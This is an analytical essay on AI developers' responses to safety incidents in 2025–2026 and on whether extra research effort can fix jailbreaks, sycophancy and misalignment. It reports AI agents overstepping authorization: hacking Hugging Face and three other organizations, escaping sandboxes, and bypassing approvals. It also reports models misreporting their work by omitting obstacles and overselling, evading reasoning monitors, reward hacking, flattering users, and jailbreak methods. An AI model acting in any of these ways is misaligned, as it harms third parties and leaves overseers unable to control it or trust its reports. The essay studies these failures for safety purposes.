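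Developers arguably already spend about the right amount on visible failures, since these drive customers away. When Leike complained about computing resources in 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety would depend on rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Much of that work would count as product development, so estimates of safety staff would miss it. This defence is weaker for dangerous jailbreaks, which mainly harm people who are not the developer's customers.

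The supply of able researchers and good ideas may also limit what money can do. One per cent of US GDP, nearly $300 billion a year, would pay for about 145,000 researchers at the illustrative $2 million per person. That is almost 400 times as many people as Glass.ai found. No government or company could hire that many qualified people within a few years, and many of those it did hire would probably repeat one another's work.

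A shortage of researchers can't explain why OpenAI denied computing power to the ones it already had. Outside testers also lack time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some of them now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several testers often have to share one connection with strict usage limits, so they can't finish large tests in time. Developers could give them more time and access without any new ideas, though longer tests might delay a launch.

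Some developers also leave safeguards switched off inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who thinks this may have contributed to some of the security incidents of 2026. Developers can have good reason to switch off the classifiers in a hacking test, since they would hide what the model can do. But that doesn't justify switching off the monitoring too, as Anthropic did in tests where its models broke into three companies. OpenAI did have monitoring when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, but the monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

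## What developers fixed under pressure in 2025 and 2026

Emergencies show better than ordinary budgets what a company could achieve if it gave a safety problem far more attention, because the company suddenly has a strong reason to act. Outsiders can also see how long the fix took and whether the problem came back. OpenAI and Anthropic went through several such emergencies between April 2025 and November 2026.

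When a model fails, what the company does matters more than how fast it responds. It can remove the cause, block one instance of the failure, or restrict what people can do with the model. Restrictions are usually the quickest. A company can switch a model off within hours, but that isn't evidence that it knows how to make the model safe.

### Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

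Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was a good reason to suspend access. It describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and argues that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. After more testing, Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

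Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped it in over 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often, although users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) presents the added limits as a response to the government's concerns.

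Some of that time went into negotiation. Anthropic's account doesn't say when the classifier was finished, so we know only that the engineering took at most 18 days. On June 26, four days before it lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to some US organizations. The government had approved those organizations, which reduced the risk, but the earlier release still suggests that the classifier wasn't the only thing holding up an agreement. Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models, computing power for joint research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks, none of which makes a classifier more accurate. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce".

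The engineering was also easier than a general repair would have been, because Anthropic already had a system for training classifiers and a written example of the behavior it had to block. By comparison, reducing false positives in biology took several weeks.

So the surge blocked one technique, the one in Amazon's report. A patient attacker might still get an answer by retrying, although Anthropic says such answers aren't detailed enough to help. The 99% figure also doesn't cover other techniques, which might work better. Anthropic said at launch, and again when Fable 5 returned, that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

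It is also doubtful that the effort went where it was most needed. According to Anthropic, government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The order covered only Anthropic's models, although Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks far better than SpaceXAI's and Google DeepMind's models in FAR.AI's tests that summer.

Eighty-one days after the suspension, on September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and let people use it to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. Anthropic was now allowing some of the behavior described in Amazon's report. Either that behavior had never been very dangerous, as Anthropic maintained, or the company had become willing to accept more risk. In both cases, the July classifier is weak evidence about how hard jailbreaks are to prevent.

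### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's emergency was more serious because its own agents caused the damage. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ended on July 13, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

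On August 7, OpenAI paused internal work on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, where the work didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Reuters. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety. This pause lasted two weeks and covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

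OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on September 3, 45 days after it traced the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, modeled on the incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

If that result holds outside the test, OpenAI quickly made progress on a cause of the incident, the model's tendency to overstep. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident, so it knew which behavior to train against. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this difficulty and reports a study in which some models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better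 in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so a score of 0% is probably some evidence of good behavior there, though it doesn't guarantee a rate of 0%.

The improvement in Astra didn't prevent the next incident. On September 20, 23 days after the largest run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and again stopped training its most capable models.

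The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and improved monitoring. It resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred.

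If 11 days of searching turned up that many ways out, OpenAI had searched too little before. That suggests neglect, and a shortage of staff is a poor excuse when AI agents can do much of the searching. But no one can tell from the search how many flaws remain. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more skill may still exist.

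One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. People using released versions therefore remained exposed to the flaw for months, until OpenAI reported it and the developers released the correction.

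In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches. By late October, OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

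Barring internet access takes away a model's opportunity to overstep online, but doesn't change what it will do if it gets the chance. The restriction may also make it harder to train models for work on the live web. OpenAI could impose it within days because doing so didn't require understanding why its models overstep.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Less than a month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 0% on the test of overstepping. The new problem suggests that developers may have to secure good behavior again in each new version.

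OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. According to passages from the card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. Because the card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the new model could still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

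OpenAI also found that jailbreak resistance had got worse, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models face harder situations and are more likely to notice a test. That may be too pessimistic, but after the two months OpenAI seems to be roughly back where it was in September.

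An independent test found more encouraging results on reward hacking, which means exploiting a gap in an evaluation to get a high score without doing the task. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack makes this relevant to measure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the following rates from the testing company Gray Swan across 25 scenarios.

| Model (developer) | Rate of reward hacking |
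|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best-known incidents, took the top seven places. Gray Swan also tests safeguards for Anthropic, but says it pays for these public assessments itself. The results don't include how often the two companies' models cheated before the summer, so they can't prove that the emergencies caused the difference. But they show that current models can avoid rates above 50%, and Google and SpaceXAI could probably lower theirs a great deal with existing methods.

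### Anthropic's pauses and reassigned engineers

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. It reported on August 31 that it had responded by halting outside evaluations of hacking skills and pausing its riskier training environments, the artificial settings in which models practice tasks, for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

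That is more people than Glass.ai's disputed count of the company's full-time safety staff. So a large developer can find many workers quickly once it decides to. But reliability and privacy are broad fields, and many of the 150 may have worked on problems that have little to do with models overstepping their limits.

Engineers can fix a misconfigured test fairly easily because they know how it is supposed to work, but training a model not to exploit the mistake is harder. Anthropic reports some progress on this with Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1. When given an impossible task, it is significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to reach resources outside its test environment. It is also less likely to justify an action by reasoning that the situation is only a simulation, and it cheats less in training.

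The reassigned engineers probably deserve little of the credit for that, because Anthropic released the model on September 1, only 33 days after it disclosed the break-ins, and much of the training must have been under way already. Mythos 5.1 can still sometimes bypass the approvals and automatic checks meant to control it. Anthropic also admits that it has tested fewer impossible tasks than it would like, and that its automated audit gives less insight into very long tasks and groups of agents working together. These gaps are concerning because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together on an attack that summer.

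Halting evaluations has the unusual drawback that the company learns less about its models while the tests are suspended. It is a sensible emergency measure when the tests themselves cause harm, but a poor long-term one.

Reuters reported on September 9 that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The incident may have happened before the changes, so the disclosure is not clear evidence that they had failed. In November, the company delayed training and moved more staff to safety without a new incident to prompt it, which shows that a company can surge without a crisis.

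### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI dealt with an earlier emergency much faster. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Users noticed immediately. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

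The whole reversal took four days because OpenAI had a better version to go back to. Going back removed the update's other improvements, but OpenAI could add those again later. Developers can't fix jailbreaks or hallucinations this way, because no earlier model is free of them.

In its review in early May, OpenAI put much of the blame on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of agreeable answers, and the company believed the new signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests and a trial with users looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. This was underinvestment, since a test for flattery isn't hard to build. OpenAI promised afterwards to add one and to let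 such concerns block a release.

The reversal removed the cause of the sudden increase, but the restored model still flattered people somewhat. Stronger evidence of a decline came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI trained that model directly against flattery by scoring its answers and using the score as a reward. In OpenAI's offline tests, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of nearly two-thirds. In an early measurement of real conversations, flattery fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

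A drop of that size in a little over three months suggests that targeted work is effective at reducing flattery. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and a score can improve more than the underlying behavior when developers also use it in training.

The fix also displeased many users, who found GPT-5 cold, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in the experiments rated flattering answers as better and trusted them more. As long as developers train chatbots to please users, they will have to keep working against flattery, and some of their customers will dislike the result.

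### A common scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 took longer to produce a result. Anthropic argued that companies and governments needed an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, and on July 3 *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company had published a draft.

The draft from Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
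2. how many different tasks it works on
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
4. how easily others can find it

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets level 0, regardless of its other scores.

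Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate level 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By this rule, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would also get level 0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a scale. Another weakness of the rule is that when all the leading models improve together, a jailbreak of any one of them adds less to what attackers can already get elsewhere, so its rating can fall while attackers as a group become more dangerous.

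In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. The four factors listed by Business Standard are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's draft, so the months in between were probably spent more on reaching agreement than on developing new ideas. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21. Ratings could help governments and companies direct the next surge of effort at a more dangerous jailbreak than the one that set off the last surge, though they don't block attacks themselves.

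The table lists each response, with times counted from the event named in the first column unless it gives another starting point.

| Trigger | Time to response | Kind of fix | Price | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order over a Fable 5 jailbreak, June 12, 2026 | Withdrawn the same day, back after 19 days | Restricted use, then blocked one technique | 19 days offline, more false positives | Anthropic allowed vulnerability searches from September |
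| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 18 days from tracing the attack to the first reported pause | Restricted training, changed the model's behavior | Two-week pause, largest run on hold until August 28 | Another model gained internet access on September 20 |
| That second incident, September 20, 2026 | Training resumed after 11 days | Patched flaws, barred internet access | 11 days without frontier training | Outside reviewers had not verified the patches to production safeguards |
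| GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay in scope, September 2026 | Nearly two months to a replacement | Withheld the model | A delayed release | GPT-6.2 omits known obstacles more often than GPT-6 |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 30, 2026 | Report on the response after 32 days | Restricted tests and training, moved about 150 engineers | Several weeks without some tests and training | The next model oversteps less but can still bypass approvals |
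| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 25, 2025 | First change after 2 days, reversal after 4 | Removed a recent cause | Loss of the update's other improvements | Less flattery in GPT-5 by OpenAI's measures, but some remains |
| Lack of a common jailbreak scale, June 2026 | About five months to version 1.0 | Agreed a way to set priorities | No direct loss for users | Comments open until December 21, 2026 |

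## When a rush of effort solves a research problem

A large developer can quickly double or triple the staff on a research problem and still miss the deadline, because research rarely speeds up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

### Why ten times the staff isn't ten times as fast

Newcomers slow a team down before they speed it up. Suppose a team of ten hires ten more people, each of whom takes up half of a colleague's time for three months and gets nothing done until then. The team works at half its old speed for three months and at twice its old speed afterwards. It takes four and a half months to catch up with where it would have been without hiring, so hiring does harm if the deadline is sooner than that. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, made this argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Programmers now use the name Brooks's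 law for his conclusion that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Larger groups also spend more of their time on coordination. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Managers can avoid most of these conversations by splitting the group into teams, but then somebody has to make the teams' work fit together.

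Researchers also repeat one another's work. If ten teams each pick one of ten promising approaches at random, they will try six or seven different approaches on average. A hundred teams would almost certainly try all ten, so ten times the effort covers only about one and a half times as many approaches. The repeats have some value, since one team may succeed where another made a mistake.

A crude way to allow for all this is to assume that speed grows with the square root of staff. If a problem would take the present workforce 10 years, ten times as many people would need 10/√10, or about 3.2 years. If 2 of the 10 years are sequential time, which extra people cannot shorten, the time to completion is

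*T* = 2 + 8/√*n*,

where *n* is the factor by which the workforce grows. Ten times the staff would then need about 4.5 years, and a hundred times would need 2.8.

The square root is only an assumption, and the right figure surely differs between tasks. Testers can divide the work of trying thousands of known jailbreaks on a model almost perfectly, but researchers may not be able to split up the work of finding out why refusals fail to generalize.

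### What the United States could rush in wartime

The American research effort in World War II is probably the best historical example of a surge. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, describe how a committee of eight grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which employed nearly 1,500 people at its peak. Its yearly spending rose from $6.2 million to $162.5 million in three years. The work it funded contributed to radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb.

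Most of this research was applied, because the urgency of the war forced OSRD to work largely from existing basic science. The American radar programme, for instance, relied on the cavity magnetron, a British device for generating microwaves.

The atomic bomb was a partial exception, since OSRD began by paying universities to answer basic questions about fission. But scientists had discovered fission before the war, and by late 1941 the main obstacle was producing enough material for a bomb. OSRD funded all five possible methods and began planning pilot plants before anyone knew which would work. By early 1943, two had failed. Trying them one at a time would have been cheaper but could easily have outlasted the war.

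Parallel bets of this kind work best when they can fail for different reasons. If each of five methods has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five depend on the same undiscovered fact, they will tend to fail together, and that chance may be little more than 30%.

Two of OSRD's medical programmes failed during the war. One organized companies to make and test thousands of possible malaria drugs. It led to chloroquine, an important treatment, but too late for the troops. The other spent heavily on trying to synthesize penicillin, which Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, and others had considered the best way to produce large quantities. These leaders were well informed and still misjudged which method would work, but the failure mattered little because they had also funded a programme that learned to produce natural penicillin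 at scale.

This record probably makes surges of effort look more reliable than they are, because OSRD mostly worked on problems that existing science had some chance of solving. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, also caution against generalizing too far from the war to other settings.

### Vaccines against Covid-19 and HIV

A more recent success is the development of Covid-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, call it the most successful part of the pandemic response and note that the government explicitly modeled the programme on the wartime bomb project.

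When Operation Warp Speed began, researchers had already studied related coronaviruses and knew which protein a vaccine should target, and companies had spent years developing the mRNA technology that two of the vaccines used. Researchers could also clearly measure whether a vaccine worked by giving it to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then counting how many in each group fell ill. Because the virus was spreading so fast, trials could produce results within months. The government backed several candidates at once and paid for manufacturing before the results were in.

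Decades of funding have not yet produced an HIV vaccine that regulators would license. HIV mutates quickly and inserts its genes into the DNA of a patient's cells. Most people recover from Covid-19, so researchers knew that the immune system could beat it, but the immune system almost never clears HIV. Researchers also have no laboratory measurement that reliably predicts whether an HIV vaccine will protect people, so they have to run large trials that take years. Each failure may teach them only a little about what to try next.

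The comparison shows that years of generous funding and widely shared urgency don't guarantee a solution, but it can't isolate the effect of effort because the viruses are so different. The search for HIV drugs went much better than the search for a vaccine. Antiretroviral drugs control the infection in most people who take them consistently, although they don't cure it. A field can therefore prevent most of the harm from a problem without finding the solution everyone wants.

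### What a surge could do for the three problems

These cases suggest that a surge of effort is most likely to succeed when the basic science already exists, a quick test can separate good ideas from bad ones, and researchers have several approaches to try at once.

Jailbreaks that attackers have already published meet all of these conditions. A developer with weak safeguards is in roughly the same position as wartime penicillin producers, who had a working drug and needed to make enough of it. The developer could copy published classifier designs, test them automatically, and probably see large gains within months.

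A rush of effort is less effective against expert attackers. Developers have several defences to try, but each one has to go through successive rounds of attack and repair, and adding testers doesn't let those rounds run at the same time.

A surge of effort on hallucination would probably help most with short factual questions, whose answers are quick to check. For long legal or medical answers, new money might be best spent on better ways of checking them. That would speed up later research, even if the error rate hardly fell at first.

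Researchers can quickly test a proposed defence against adversarial examples, but they still lack an idea that passes. The closest wartime parallel is the malaria programme, in which researchers screened thousands of candidate drugs and couldn't predict when one would succeed. A surge of effort would allow many more attempts, which could be worthwhile, but nobody could promise a solution by a particular date.

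### Whether AI researchers change the arithmetic

Software can avoid some of the delays that Brooks described. A company can start a hundred copies of an AI researcher in minutes, and none of them needs months of training by a colleague. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, three researchers in an Anthropic programme, published a direct test of how useful such copies are, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten faults in other models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

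Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
2. A monitor, also an AI, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.

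The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result each method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would close three-quarters of its gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which discouraged them from neglecting any one benchmark. For example, closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third gives an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%.

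The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For each fault, they also beat the untrained models on an extra benchmark that the agents had never seen. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger as well.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to write up a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

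Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The headline figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for the people, also compare the agents' best methods with an average human proposal. Anthropic reports that the agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%.

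Cost may be the more important difference. The study's human researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 one person would earn in eight hours.

But the agents duplicated one another's work, as people do. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. Sharing results seemed to help. When the researchers removed the shared forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3%, though each arrangement had only one trial.

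### What the experiment leaves out

The results give little evidence about the best-defended chatbots. Chen and colleagues chose small models with plenty of room to improve, and the jailbreak benchmarks used known kinds of attack. No experts spent weeks looking for ways around the finished defences. The study counted a claim as a "hallucination" if a supplied document didn't support it, which is easier to check than whether a birthday is invented. The ten faults didn't include adversarial images.

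The fixes may also have noticeably weakened the models' other abilities. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, but the check was too imprecise to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, and for five faults, including jailbreaks and hallucination, they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. In these runs the check also didn't directly measure whether the models refused more harmless requests, though the researchers tested for this later on larger models.

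One of those later tests was closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, these figures come from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was optimizing its score on. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last after further training on other tasks.

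Some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them because the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the monitor relied on signs of cheating in the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic warns that it might not catch future models.

The experiment could proceed quickly because each training run took only half an hour. Chen and colleagues note that more serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. If five agents shared 150 attempts, each would make 30. If each attempt took three days and built on the last, the work would take 90 days however many chips the company bought. AI can shorten the thinking between experiments, but if half of the 2 sequential years in the earlier illustration is spent waiting for results, thinking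 ten times as fast only cuts the total to 1.1 years.

AI labor will probably help least with work that is hard to check. In April 2026, Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, reported in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the models he used on difficult projects often oversold unfinished work and played down problems. Asking another AI to review the work helped, but the reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. If the same happened in safety research, a surge of AI labor could produce many convincing papers but little progress.

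### Slowing development to gain time

Since a surge can't shorten sequential time, another option is to postpone the date by which developers need the solution. The problem above has 2 years of work that must be done in sequence and 8 that people can share. If dangerous models were three years away, the field would need 64 times its present staff to finish in time. With one extra year it would need 16 times, and with two only about seven. Delay is valuable because cutting the last few months from a schedule takes so many more people.

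In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development. He had become more worried because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He argues that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities and spent it on alignment. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to make operations more reliable, improve alignment, work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and do more testing.

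Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is plausible for agents that escape their test environments. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, because in 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed causes that still seem to fit today's models.

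In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full pause but wants limits on how companies use AI to build better AI. To slow development, he suggests a law could require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait.

Some critics doubt that measures like these would gain enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years, not one or two, and therefore probably an agreement with China, since the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates the delays with a model of AI progress:

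| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for every new model | about 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks until the same point |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model | 2–3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |

These medians are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. The six-week delay gains so little in the model because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Delaying one product therefore gives safety researchers much less extra time than the delay lasts.

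Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The disagreement with Lifland comes down to the same point. An extra year or two is enough if the remaining work is mostly careful engineering, but perhaps not if it requires discoveries that nobody knows how to make.

### The case that today's lessons will carry over

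Several researchers have become more optimistic about alignment because developers have learned from their mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because progress has been smooth and no new model will be far enough ahead to take control. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, also says that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models.

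Models also understand human values better than some experts expected. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could teach an AI what people value. Pretraining on human writing has since given language models much of that understanding, though they won't necessarily act on it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

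If these optimists are right, developers will handle future flaws much as they have handled jailbreaks and sycophancy. They will release a flawed model, notice the flaw, and assign people to work on it before the next model is much more dangerous.

### Faults that nobody can see

That process depends on people recognizing failures. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a forum post, argues that developers can fix a fault step by step when a person can read what the model did and judge whether it was wrong. When a system is smarter than its overseers, its faults may be too subtle or complicated for them to notice. Leike accepts this limit and describes current alignment work as being on "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

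Measured progress could then mislead. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves on 10% of tasks, and testers can recognize 90% of those cases. If training removes only the cases they can recognize, the measured rate falls from 9% to zero, but the true rate is still 1%. Training could also teach the model to hide some faults that were previously visible. The commenter who warned in 2022 against taking too much comfort from a fix for jailbreaks had a similar concern.

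Some faults already escape testing. After Claude models broke into real organizations during hacking tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic could add these tests because it had found out about the break-ins, but a more capable model might have left no trace of them.

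Greenblatt expects visible and hidden faults to develop differently. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the overselling and cheating he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought similar behavior was very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work. Transformer quotes him as saying that once models are far beyond human ability, "lots of stuff starts breaking down." But he also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and much more safety work could reduce the risk from misalignment to about 7%.

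Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to its probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and correct the design. They argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developer just retrains it until the behavior is rare, without learning what went wrong inside it.

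This is not true of every case. OpenAI linked GPT-4o's flattery to a particular training signal and later reduced it by training against it directly. Anthropic investigated the break-ins but found no single root cause, and it could only hypothesize about why biased reasoning, one contributing fault, had become less common in newer models. Neither company could diagnose its model with nearly the precision of NASA's engineers.

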